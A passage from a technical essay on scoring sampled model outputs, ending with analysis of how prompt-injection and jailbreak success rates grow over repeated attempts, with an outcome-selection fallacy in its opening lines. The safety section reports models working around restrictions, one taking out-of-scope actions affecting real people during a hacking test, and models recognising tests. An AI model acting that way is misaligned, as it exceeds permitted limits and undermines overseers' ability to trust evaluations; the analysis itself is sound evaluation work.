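Proper scores have the same problem if the evaluator selects cases by outcome. If only rainy days are scored, the Brier score for a forecast probability q of rain is (1 − q)², so a forecaster does best by announcing a 100% chance of rain every day. Similarly, an evaluation restricted to junctions where the car turned would favour a model that always predicts a turn. The evaluator can safely select cases by the forecast, for example by checking all the days on which a forecaster gave a high chance of a storm.

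Weighted scores let an evaluator emphasise extremes without this problem. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* integrates the Brier score only over the thresholds of interest. Allen describes an equivalent method for samples. To focus on temperatures above 30 degrees, the evaluator raises every lower value to 30, in both the samples and the outcome, and then computes the ordinary CRPS.

Suppose one forecast gives a 20% chance of 35 degrees and an 80% chance of 24, while another gives a 100% chance of 35. If the temperature turns out to be 26, the first scores 0.2 and the second is penalized for its false alarm with a score of 5. If it turns out to be 35, they score 3.2 and 0. When the true chance of 35 degrees is 20%, the expected scores are 0.8 and 4, so the forecast that states the true chance does better on average.

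*Outcome-weighted* scores count only the cases where an extreme outcome occurred, and compare that outcome with the forecast's distribution among extreme values. This keeps the score proper, because exaggerating the chance of an extreme no longer improves it. But the basic version doesn't measure whether the forecast gave the extreme event the right probability, and it is undefined if the forecast gave that event zero probability.

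Allen notes that weighted scores may distinguish less well between forecasts overall. For vectors, there is no standard way to turn a choice of important outcomes into a transformation of the samples, so the evaluator has to design the transformation.

### Rank histograms

A *rank histogram* shows whether a forecast was biased or had the wrong spread, which a poor score alone doesn't. For each test case, the evaluator sorts the samples from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them. With nine samples, there are ten possible positions. If the samples and the outcome come from the same distribution, each position is equally likely, so over many cases the histogram is roughly flat.

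These are the expected shares at the two ends when the true distribution is normal:

| Forecast | Outcome below all nine samples | Outcome above all nine samples | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the true spread | 24% | 24% | High at both ends |
| Twice the true spread | 2% | 2% | High in the middle |
| One standard deviation too high | 34% | 2% | Sloping |

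A rank histogram handles one number at a time. For a path or a map, the evaluator can draw a histogram for each component, or for a summary such as the total.

*Sonny-ENS* reports a related number, the spread–skill ratio, which divides the spread of the ensemble members by the typical error of their average and corrects for ensemble size. A ratio below 1 indicates too little spread, and a ratio above 1 indicates too much.

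Neither check proves that individual forecasts are good. Marcotte and colleagues cite a 2001 example by Hamill in which every forecast is biased but the histogram is flat. This can happen because forecasts that are too high or too low put extra outcomes at the two ends of the histogram, while forecasts with too much spread put extra outcomes in the middle. Roberts points out that the spread–skill ratio can also hide errors if too much spread in some conditions offsets too little in others. Separate histograms for different kinds of forecast, such as calm and stormy days, can reveal these errors, provided the evaluator sorts the days by the forecast rather than the outcome.

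## Proper scores for sampled text

The energy score depends on how far each sample is from the outcome, but text has no natural measure of distance. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" differ by two letters but mean opposite things, while two good summaries of the same article may share few words.

The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability that the model gave to the real text. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) cite a proof in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that it is essentially the only proper score with this property. Other proper scores, such as the Brier score, depend on the probabilities of all possible texts, and the number of these grows exponentially with length. Most evaluations of language modelling therefore use the average logarithmic score, known as cross-entropy.

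But an evaluator often can't get the probabilities and has only samples. Some companies don't release them, and some kinds of model can't calculate them. The probability of a final answer to a maths problem is hard to compute for any model that reasons in text, because the model can reach the same answer in countless ways.

*Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) works out which scores an evaluator can estimate from samples without bias. The expected value of anything computed from n samples is a polynomial in the model's probabilities, of degree at most n. The Brier score contains squared probabilities, so an unbiased estimate needs two samples. A logarithm is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of samples is enough for an unbiased estimate of the logarithmic score.

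Letting the number of samples vary avoids this problem. For example, an evaluator can keep drawing until a sample matches the reference. If that happens on draw N, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) equals the logarithmic score exactly in expectation. But a text with a probability of one in a billion takes a billion draws on average.

### Two samples and a reference

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed a score that uses only samples. Their model predicts a vector that stands for several tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and it can't calculate the probability of any particular text. They write the Brier score so that higher is better and 1 is perfect:

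2P(y) − the sum of P(x)² over all possible texts x,

where P(y) is the probability of the reference y. The sum of squares is the chance that two independent samples are identical, so the evaluator can estimate both parts by counting matches. For samples x₁ and x₂, the estimate is

1[x₁ = y] + 1[x₂ = y] − 1[x₁ = x₂],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. There are only three possible results:

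| Two samples | Estimate |
|---|---|
| At least one matches the reference | 1 |
| Neither matches, and they differ from each other | 0 |
| Neither matches, and they are identical | −1 |

The expected score is therefore coverage at k = 2 minus the chance that both samples make the same mistake. Without this subtraction, a model could raise its expected score by leaving out the rarest of three outcomes, as in the junction example.

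To compute the BrierLM metric, the evaluator stops at some point in a human-written text and has the model continue it twice. The evaluator compares the first n tokens of each continuation with the next n tokens of the real text, counting a match only if all n are the same. The average of the estimate over many stopping points is called Brier-n. BrierLM is the geometric mean of Brier-1 to Brier-4, multiplied by 100. If the four scores were 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, BrierLM would be 14.1.

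Longer sequences rarely match. If two samples have a 50% chance of agreeing on each token, they agree on four tokens in a row 6% of the time and on twenty about once in a million. For whole pages, the estimate would almost always be 0, whether the model is good or bad.

The true distribution still gets the highest geometric mean, because it maximises all four scores. Unlike the four scores, the geometric mean is biased, but the bias matters little with enough text.

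Shao and colleagues computed BrierLM and cross-entropy for conventional language models at many stages of training. The two scores had a correlation of −0.966 and a rank correlation of −0.991 (negative because lower cross-entropy is better). Much of this correlation probably arises because both scores improve during training, so it is weaker evidence that they would agree about two similar, fully trained models.

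The two scores also weigh errors differently. If a model raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.01% to 0.1%, its logarithmic score improves by 2.3, but its Brier score improves by less than 0.002. BrierLM is therefore a poor test of how well a model predicts rare words. Because it always starts from human-written text, it also doesn't measure whether a model recovers from its own earlier mistakes.

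### Final answers

Exact matches are much more common among short final answers. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 60% of the time. Model A's wrong answers are all different, while model B always gives the same wrong answer. For both models, at least one of two samples is correct 84% of the time. Model A never repeats a mistake, so its expected score is 0.84. Both of model B's samples give its wrong answer 16% of the time, which lowers its expected score to 0.68.

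Both models are equally accurate, but the difference between them matters to a user who checks an answer by asking twice. Model A's two answers agree 36% of the time, and are always right when they do. Model B's agree 52% of the time, but 31% of those agreements are wrong. If both models were right only 40% of the time, a majority vote over many samples would pick the right answer with A and a wrong one with B, and their scores would be 0.64 and 0.28.

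A higher score isn't always better for the user, though. Dragoi and colleagues' two models both have 50% accuracy. The one that solves every task half the time scores 0.75 if its wrong answers are scattered, while the more consistent one scores 0 if it repeats the same wrong answer on each task it never solves.

With more than two samples, the evaluator can use every pair. The estimate is twice the share of correct samples, minus the share of matching pairs. As with the energy score, pairing a sample with itself would make the score improper.

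The evaluator also has to decide which answers count as the same, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) treats all responses without a final answer as the same "empty" answer, so two responses that reach the length limit before answering count as a repeated mistake.

Fan also rearranges the formula to show what accuracy rewards:

accuracy = ½ × Brier score + ½ × the chance that two samples agree.

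The second term is the same whether the agreed answer is right or wrong. Fan argues that reinforcement learning on accuracy therefore makes a model's most common answer more common even when it is wrong. After 150 training steps, a small Qwen model's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.5% to 55.7%. Coverage with 16 samples stayed at 83.6%, and the accuracy of a 16-sample vote fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. These results fit the argument, but the fall in vote accuracy is only six problems out of 500. In simulations, Fan's alternative, which trains mainly on the Brier score, preserved more coverage than ordinary training.

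### Similarity instead of exact matches

Exact matching gives no credit for saying the same thing in other words. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, it scores 0.5 instead of 1. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) uses kernel scores, which can replace exact matches with degrees of similarity. A model does well if its samples resemble the reference, with a penalty if they resemble each other. If similarity is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the kernel score is the Brier score. To give partial credit, the evaluator can use a neural network that turns each text into an *embedding*, a vector that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The evaluator can then compute the similarity of two embeddings with the exponential formula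 that Allen describes for vectors.

The kernel score needs only one reference per question. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, contrasts it with maximum mean discrepancy, a popular way to evaluate generated images. Maximum mean discrepancy differs from the kernel score only by a constant that depends on the target, but it requires several target samples.

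The score is proper with any fixed embedding, because the evaluator transforms the samples and the reference in the same way. But it can be strictly proper only for the distribution of embeddings. If two texts have the same embedding, a model can swap one for the other without changing its score. If the network puts "The drug is safe" close to "The drug is unsafe", confusing them barely affects the model's score. A wrong number in a long, otherwise correct answer may be just as hard to detect. An evaluator can check for this beforehand by comparing the embeddings of answers that differ in one important fact.

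Cosine similarity, which uses only the angle between two embeddings, makes the score depend only on the average direction of the samples. A model that gives two opposite opinions equally often could score the same as one that always gives an opinion in between. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) illustrates the problem with two different predictions for the next token. Both have the same average token embedding, so their squared errors are equal, but their Brier-based losses are 0.27 and 0.57. The exponential formula doesn't have this weakness.

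There is less evidence on how well the full score ranks language models. In their experiments with text, Gruber and Buettner used only the similarity among samples, which requires no reference, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. On two question sets, CoQA and TriviaQA, this worked better than other measures of uncertainty for almost every model size they tested. In speech generation, however, the samples were more alike where the model did badly, so agreement among samples can't replace comparing them with a reference.

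### Points extracted by a language model

Another approach is to turn a text into a list of yes/no statements and score those. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, do this for students who review each other's homework:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of an assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the base case is correct".
2. For each homework submission, it records whether the instructor's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't mention it. The share of agreement becomes the default forecast for that point.
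3. It reads the student's review in the same way. If the student doesn't mention a point, the default forecast is used in place of an opinion.
4. A proper score compares the student's position on each point with the instructor's, and the results are added up.

Suppose the base case is correct in 80% of submissions, and the Brier score is calculated as a squared error. A student who writes that the base case is correct without checking it has an expected penalty of 0.20. Leaving out that claim counts as a forecast of 80% and has an expected penalty of 0.16, so the student does better by leaving it out than by bluffing.

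Many proper scores would work in the last step. Lu and colleagues choose the one that best fits the grades instructors gave the reviews. Across 22 assignments in two algorithms courses, its correlation with those grades was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for an earlier version that they hadn't fitted to them.

This method is proper under two assumptions. The first is that students are either certain about a point or have no information beyond the default forecast. A student who is 90% sure has no way to express that. The second is that the language model interprets the instructor's review correctly and misreads a student's position no more than half the time. A poor list of points doesn't make the score improper, but an error that the list doesn't cover, such as a false claim about something the instructor never discussed, doesn't affect the score.

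This method also scores one text, not the distribution of texts a model might produce. Averaging its scores over samples would reward a model for always writing the review with the best expected score. To score the distribution, an evaluator could treat the share of samples that agree with a point as the forecast for that point, with the usual correction for a finite number of samples. Scoring each point separately would still miss contradictions between points.

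Asking a language model to grade the text directly is simpler but easier to exploit. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The tests checked whether removing information lowered scores and whether changes that added none, such as appending filler sentences, raised them. Language-model judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to these manipulations. Metrics that estimate how much information a text shares with its reference were more robust, and the most robust compared the texts statement by statement.

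### Tasks with a distribution to match

A distributional score makes sense when the outcome is uncertain, as in a written forecast of an election, or when different people would give different valid answers. Simulated surveys fit the second case because they are meant to reproduce how opinions vary. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses political opinion polls and questions that 100 people answered, such as what people read besides books.

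A model can get the averages right and still get the distribution wrong. *Beyond Averages* (2026) had models simulate shoppers in an unpublished Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. The models reproduced the main differences between experimental conditions fairly well. But for the number of packets bought, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that used the same overall distribution for every condition. Asking the models to reason explicitly made the match worse.

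An accurate overall distribution can also hide errors about groups. Suppose two political parties of equal size are each split evenly on a question, but a model has every member of one say yes and every member of the other say no. The model's overall split is still 50–50, which is correct. Scored against individual answers, with higher scores being better, the model's expected Brier score is 0, while the true distribution for each party would get 0.5.

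Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a milder version of this in four language models, using ten questions from a US survey and 16 from an international one. The models matched the overall distributions reasonably well but exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The models also gave the real answers a lower probability than a simple baseline did using only each person's demographic details.

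Those probabilities came from asking the models to state a distribution, but a model's samples may not follow the distribution it states. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Across five families of distributions, the model stated the right family and parameters for at least 90% of the targets, but its samples were far from those targets. Larger models were no better at sampling. So an evaluator should score whichever output the user will rely on.

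Arabi and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. On average, this distance is above zero even for a perfect model, because a finite sample rarely matches the target exactly. For example, ten flips of a fair coin have an expected distance of 0.12 from a 50–50 split. An absolute difference isn't a polynomial, so by Frongillo and colleagues' result no fixed number of samples gives an unbiased estimate. Arabi and colleagues instead subtract the distance expected from a perfect sampler. With squared differences, the evaluator can remove the bias by counting matching pairs of samples.

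The choice of distance can also affect whether a simulation looks good. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared simulated security experts with real ones. Their answers seemed close by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but for most models they were much further apart by a measure based on chi-square. A baseline, such as the overall human distribution, makes such figures easier to interpret.

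Answer options are often ordered, for example from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which penalises a shift to a neighbouring option less than a shift to the opposite end. It also notes that a human distribution based on 15 respondents is less reliable than one based on 350. The CRPS also penalises near misses less, and an evaluator can compute it for one respondent at a time, so small groups make the average score noisier but don't bias it.

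### Tasks with one right answer or many good ones

For a maths problem with one right answer, accuracy and a proper score are both highest when the model always gives that answer. Switching from accuracy to a proper score therefore changes only how the evaluator ranks imperfect models.

Accuracy and the Brier score favour different behaviour when a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart. In an example from Fan, the answer is A for 70% of problems and B for the other 30%, which have a subtle extra condition. A model that always answers A has an accuracy of 70% and a Brier score of 0.40. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has a lower accuracy, 58%, but a better Brier score, 0.58.

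The first model is better for a user who takes a single sample, but the second is better if a checker can pick out the correct answer or the developer plans further training, because B still appears among its samples. A majority vote over many samples from the second model would also return A, matching the first model's 70% accuracy.

Other tasks have many good answers but no correct frequency for each one. A software bug may have several valid repairs, and users need one that works, regardless of whether the model produces each repair as often as human programmers would. Tests therefore measure success more directly than a comparison of distributions.

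For a creative prompt, such as a request for a poem about the sea, the reference is just one of many responses that people might have written. Over thousands of prompts, a proper score would reward a model for writing as those people do, clichés and weak poems included. That is the right target for imitating a group of writers, but a reader who wants a good poem would be better served by a model that leaves out the bad ones.

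## Repeated attempts in safety evaluation

Coverage usually overstates what a user gets, because the user can't tell which sample is the good one. But someone attacking an AI system can try again after each failure and normally sees when an attempt has worked, because the stolen data arrives or the model does what it had refused to do. The attacker therefore acts as a selector, and a security test that allows only one attempt understates the risk.

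The attacker often doesn't need to select the successful attempt. If an agent sends money to the wrong account on the tenth attempt, the money is gone whether or not the attacker was watching. The nine failures only took some time and carried some risk of detection.

Most published figures concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Others concern *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get past a model's safeguards. The usual measure is *attack success within k attempts*, the share of test scenarios in which at least one of k attacks succeeds. This is pass@k with successful attacks counted instead of correct answers. The defender's all-k success is the share of scenarios in which all k attacks fail.

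### Rates that testers and developers report

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often a single attempt gets past the newest models' safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded, as did 2.9% of those about biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

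Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives rates at three values of k on a prompt-injection benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark from 1,804 attacks submitted to its public contests, covering 37 scenarios.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

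The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test.

Stating k isn't enough to make two figures comparable. Anthropic's earlier figure for Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts, less than half the 4.8% in the table. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Under the new testing rules, an older model also answers whenever a safety filter blocks a request, as in Anthropic's products.

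The attacker's strength matters even more. Anthropic also reports results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios and ran 200 times on each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column gives results with a safeguard that inspects incoming material before the model acts on it.

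| Model, with reasoning turned on | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, added safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and less safe against the stronger one. The safeguard cut the attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 by four fifths, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. The safeguard would make a large difference against an attacker with time for only a few attempts, but this benefit doesn't show up in the number of scenarios where the attacker eventually succeeded.

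The figures for Fable 5.1 are also weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. In the test with the earlier attacker, a filter for hacking-related content redirected requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The attack success rate still matters to users because they get the same mixture of models.

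Anthropic calls the threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each further attempt increases the chance of detection. Anthropic still considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test and plans to make it the main coding benchmark.

Detection can matter a great deal. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

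0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) = 29%,

compared with 98% for an attacker who makes 200 attempts with no risk of being blocked. But blocking an attacker on one system doesn't end the attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that somebody whose requests one model refuses will probably try several others, until they succeed, give up or attract attention. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that attacks developed against the more robust models in a contest were particularly likely to work on less robust ones as well, while the reverse was not true.

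Other developers' figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests, and notes that this is a share of attempts, not the probability of a real breach. VentureBeat compared what four developers publish and found differences at every step that make a quick comparison unreliable. Results also depend heavily on who attacks. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.1, the company's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

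### Whether attempts are independent

The success rate of an attack over many attempts can't be reliably calculated from its single-attempt rate. If one attempt had the same chance of success, p, in every scenario and all attempts were independent, the rate within k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula can be checked against the rates published for several models, which cover both one attempt and many. For Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, VentureBeat cited system card rates of 17.8% for one attempt on a computer-use test and 78.6% by the 200th.

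| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, earlier coding attacker | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, earlier coding attacker | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
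| Claude Sonnet 5, earlier coding attacker | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the models. But the formula's prediction is too high in every row, and for Opus 4.6 it would exceed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

Differences between scenarios are enough to explain this. Suppose that for Opus 4.5, each attempt has a 7.46% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and never succeeds in the other 37%. The average success rate per attempt is then 4.7%. Ten attempts produce at least one success in 34.0% of scenarios, and a hundred do so in 63.0%, almost exactly as reported. An attacker gains nothing by breaking the same scenario twice, and more attempts don't help in scenarios where the success rate is zero.

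The computer-use tests of newer models give more direct evidence. Against Opus 5, five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally easy, the chance of all five falling in the same one would have been about one in 38,000. Against Fable 5.1, two attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios. Attempts against Opus 5 therefore succeeded more often (0.18% vs. 0.07%) but in fewer scenarios, although Anthropic rightly says that these numbers are too small to distinguish the two models.

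Attempts can also depend on each other, because an attacker may learn from failures and do better later, or may keep repeating a bad idea. Summary rates alone don't show whether a scenario is hard for everybody or the attacker has run out of ideas. However, differences between scenarios can only push the result below the formula's value, so a result clearly above it would suggest that the attacker was learning.

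Attackers also differ. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people succeeded at least once, with an average of 133 successes each. At about 1,260 attempts per person, nearly everyone would have succeeded at least once if all had been equally skilled and persistent. Some of the others probably stopped after a few messages, so skill may explain only part of the gap. In a contest in spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The similar rates don't show that security stayed the same, because the models, targets and participants all changed between the contests.

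The benchmark results for Fable 5.1 match the formula for independent attempts, but they would do so almost regardless of how the attempts were related. Five of 7,124 runs succeeded, a rate of 0.07%, which predicts the reported rates of 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15. When a scenario has one success in n attempts, the pass@k estimator gives it a score of k/n, so the estimate rises linearly with k. Five successes are too few to show where the increase starts to slow.

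A single-attempt success rate gives only a range for the success rate after repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt rate on chemical weapons requests is 1.4%. If 1.4% of the requests always get through and the rest never do, 15 attempts would also succeed on 1.4%. If all the requests are equally likely to get through, 15 independent attempts would succeed on 19%. For Gemini 4 Neon, the range is 5.7% to 59%. The ranges overlap, so the model that looks safer after one attempt could look less safe after 15.

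Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 10,000 is just as unreliable. In the Opus 4.5 example, suppose the 37% of scenarios that seemed unbreakable have a success rate of 0.01% per attempt. The share of scenarios the attacker breaks within 100 attempts would hardly change (63.3% instead of 63.0%), but within 10,000 attempts it would be 86% instead of 63%.

### Rare failures in ordinary use

A model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it, for example by deleting files it was told to keep. A popular model completes millions of tasks and every failure counts, so the number of runs is a problem even though nobody selects the worst one. Each cell in the table below gives the chance of at least one failure, then the expected number of failures.

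| Failure rate per run | 100 runs | 10,000 runs | 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63%, 1 | nearly 100%, 100 | nearly 100%, 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1%, 0.01 | 63%, 1 | nearly 100%, 100 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01%, 0.0001 | 1%, 0.01 | 63%, 1 |

The formula for the chance of at least one failure holds only if runs are independent, but the formula for the expected number of failures holds either way. If failures cluster in one kind of task, most users will never see one and a few will see many, but the expected total stays the same.

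Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, usually to finish what the user had asked for. That rate is low, but it could still mean nearly 100 cases in a million completions.

A small test can miss even a common failure. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate (21%), a single run would miss the problem 79% of the time, and five runs would miss it about 31% of the time. Even with 43 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off,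 so the figure doesn't apply to everyday use.

When a test finds no failures at all, the evaluator can still calculate how high the rate might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. For 200 runs,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%.

If n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. So 200 clean runs are compatible with 15,000 failures in a million. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 runs. Anthropic's staff discussed behaviours so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and the company calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

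The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble those in actual use. Willison (2026) describes a challenge to make an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret. Nobody managed it in 6,000 attempts, which puts an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate if the attempts were independent. Against the same model, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in the computer-use test, and none of 200 succeeded in a coding test. The 0.05% limit therefore applies only to that email assistant and to similar attackers. Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

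The independence assumption can also fail within a single test. Fable 5.1 directly answered 2,826 requests from the stronger coding attacker, and none succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the attacker's success rate at about 0.1%. But those requests came from only 40 scenarios, and a filter had already diverted many other requests to the older model. The success rate might be much higher in a new scenario or for a request that the filter wrongly let through.

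A model may also notice that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 35% for Mythos 5.1, the company's tools linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. The paper criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. More tests of the same kind can't answer that, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

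### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. A sample counts as a success if it correctly answers a dangerous problem, and scoring the best of k samples gives a cautious upper estimate of how much they could help a user. No selector can get anything useful from 100 answers if even the best one is useless. When the best answer is good, the danger depends on whether the user could have picked it out.

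An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gave the model objectives on real software, and a program can verify whether the model met them. The success rate on the easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Best-of-k is a fair measure for tasks like these, except that it ignores the cost of the attempts and the risk of detection.

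OpenAI states the number of attempts, k, for one such test, which asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the published results, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 55.9% and 68.7%. If all tasks had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so most of the tasks it failed at first were probably too hard for it. Astra's first-attempt figure would only slightly understate its ability for an attacker who can check the result, and would not overstate it for one who can't.

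Checking an answer about biology or chemistry is much harder for someone without expertise. A jailbreaker can see that a model has stopped refusing, but not whether its answer is right. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a laboratory problem are correct. Ten samples include at least one correct answer 65% of the time, but a novice who picks one at random is right only 10% of the time. The novice could act as a selector by testing the answers in a laboratory, but each test takes time, skill and materials. If they can run only three tests, they have a 27% chance of finding a correct answer. The relevant k is the number of answers the user can test, which may be far smaller than the number the model can produce.

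Low scores are more informative than high ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of exercises in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and chemistry projects. Graders never gave any team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Because this is the maximum over all the reports, it is reassuring even though expert graders picked it out. It still covers only the teams that took part and the time they had. Anthropic also found the model poorly calibrated about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, so a user couldn't rely on it to choose among its own suggestions.

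Anthropic reported median scores instead of the best ones when it tested whether a model could run a covert influence campaign on social media. It ran each of two scenarios eight times at each difficulty level and reported results for the hardest, where Mythos 5.1's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Anthropic used a version of the model with less safety training to measure capability instead of willingness.

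A median describes a typical run, but someone who could repeat a campaign and keep the best run would do better. For normally distributed scores, the best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Using the median instead of the best run made little difference for Mythos 5.1, which could have gained at most 2.5 and 3.5 points, but Claude Sonnet 5 had a median of 18.5 in one scenario and could have gained far more. The larger uncertainty is that Claude also played the people the campaign was meant to persuade. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because success with simulated people doesn't show that the campaign would work on real ones.

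## How to report results from many samples

The right measure depends on how people will use the model. An evaluator can usually find it by asking who or what will choose among the samples, and with what information.

| Who chooses | What they can see | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the user gets one sample | Nothing to compare | Code autocomplete | Single-sample accuracy |
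| Nobody: every attempt has to work | Nothing to compare | An agent that handles refunds | All-k success |
| A selector | The samples, perhaps with test results or a judge's scores, but not the reference | A coding assistant that compares several repairs | Selected accuracy |
| A reliable checker | Whether each sample is correct | Searching for a formal proof | Coverage, with the cost of the attempts |
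| An attacker | Whether each attempt worked | Prompt injection | Attack success within k attempts |
| A planner that uses the whole distribution | All the samples, but not the outcome | Driving, weather forecasting | A strictly proper score |

The same system may need several rows. A coding agent's user accepts one repair, but an attacker may also hide instructions in the code, so the developer should report both selected accuracy and attack success. In each row, k should be close to the number of samples the user or attacker can draw, since coverage at k = 1,000 is of little use to someone buying a product that draws four.

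A checker belongs in the fourth row only if it accepts correct samples and rejects wrong ones. Unit tests that miss some bugs are a selector, so the evaluator should count wrong submissions as well as correct ones. Programmers who look at three suggestions are also selectors, but measuring their selected accuracy requires recording which suggestion they choose.

### What to state beside the score

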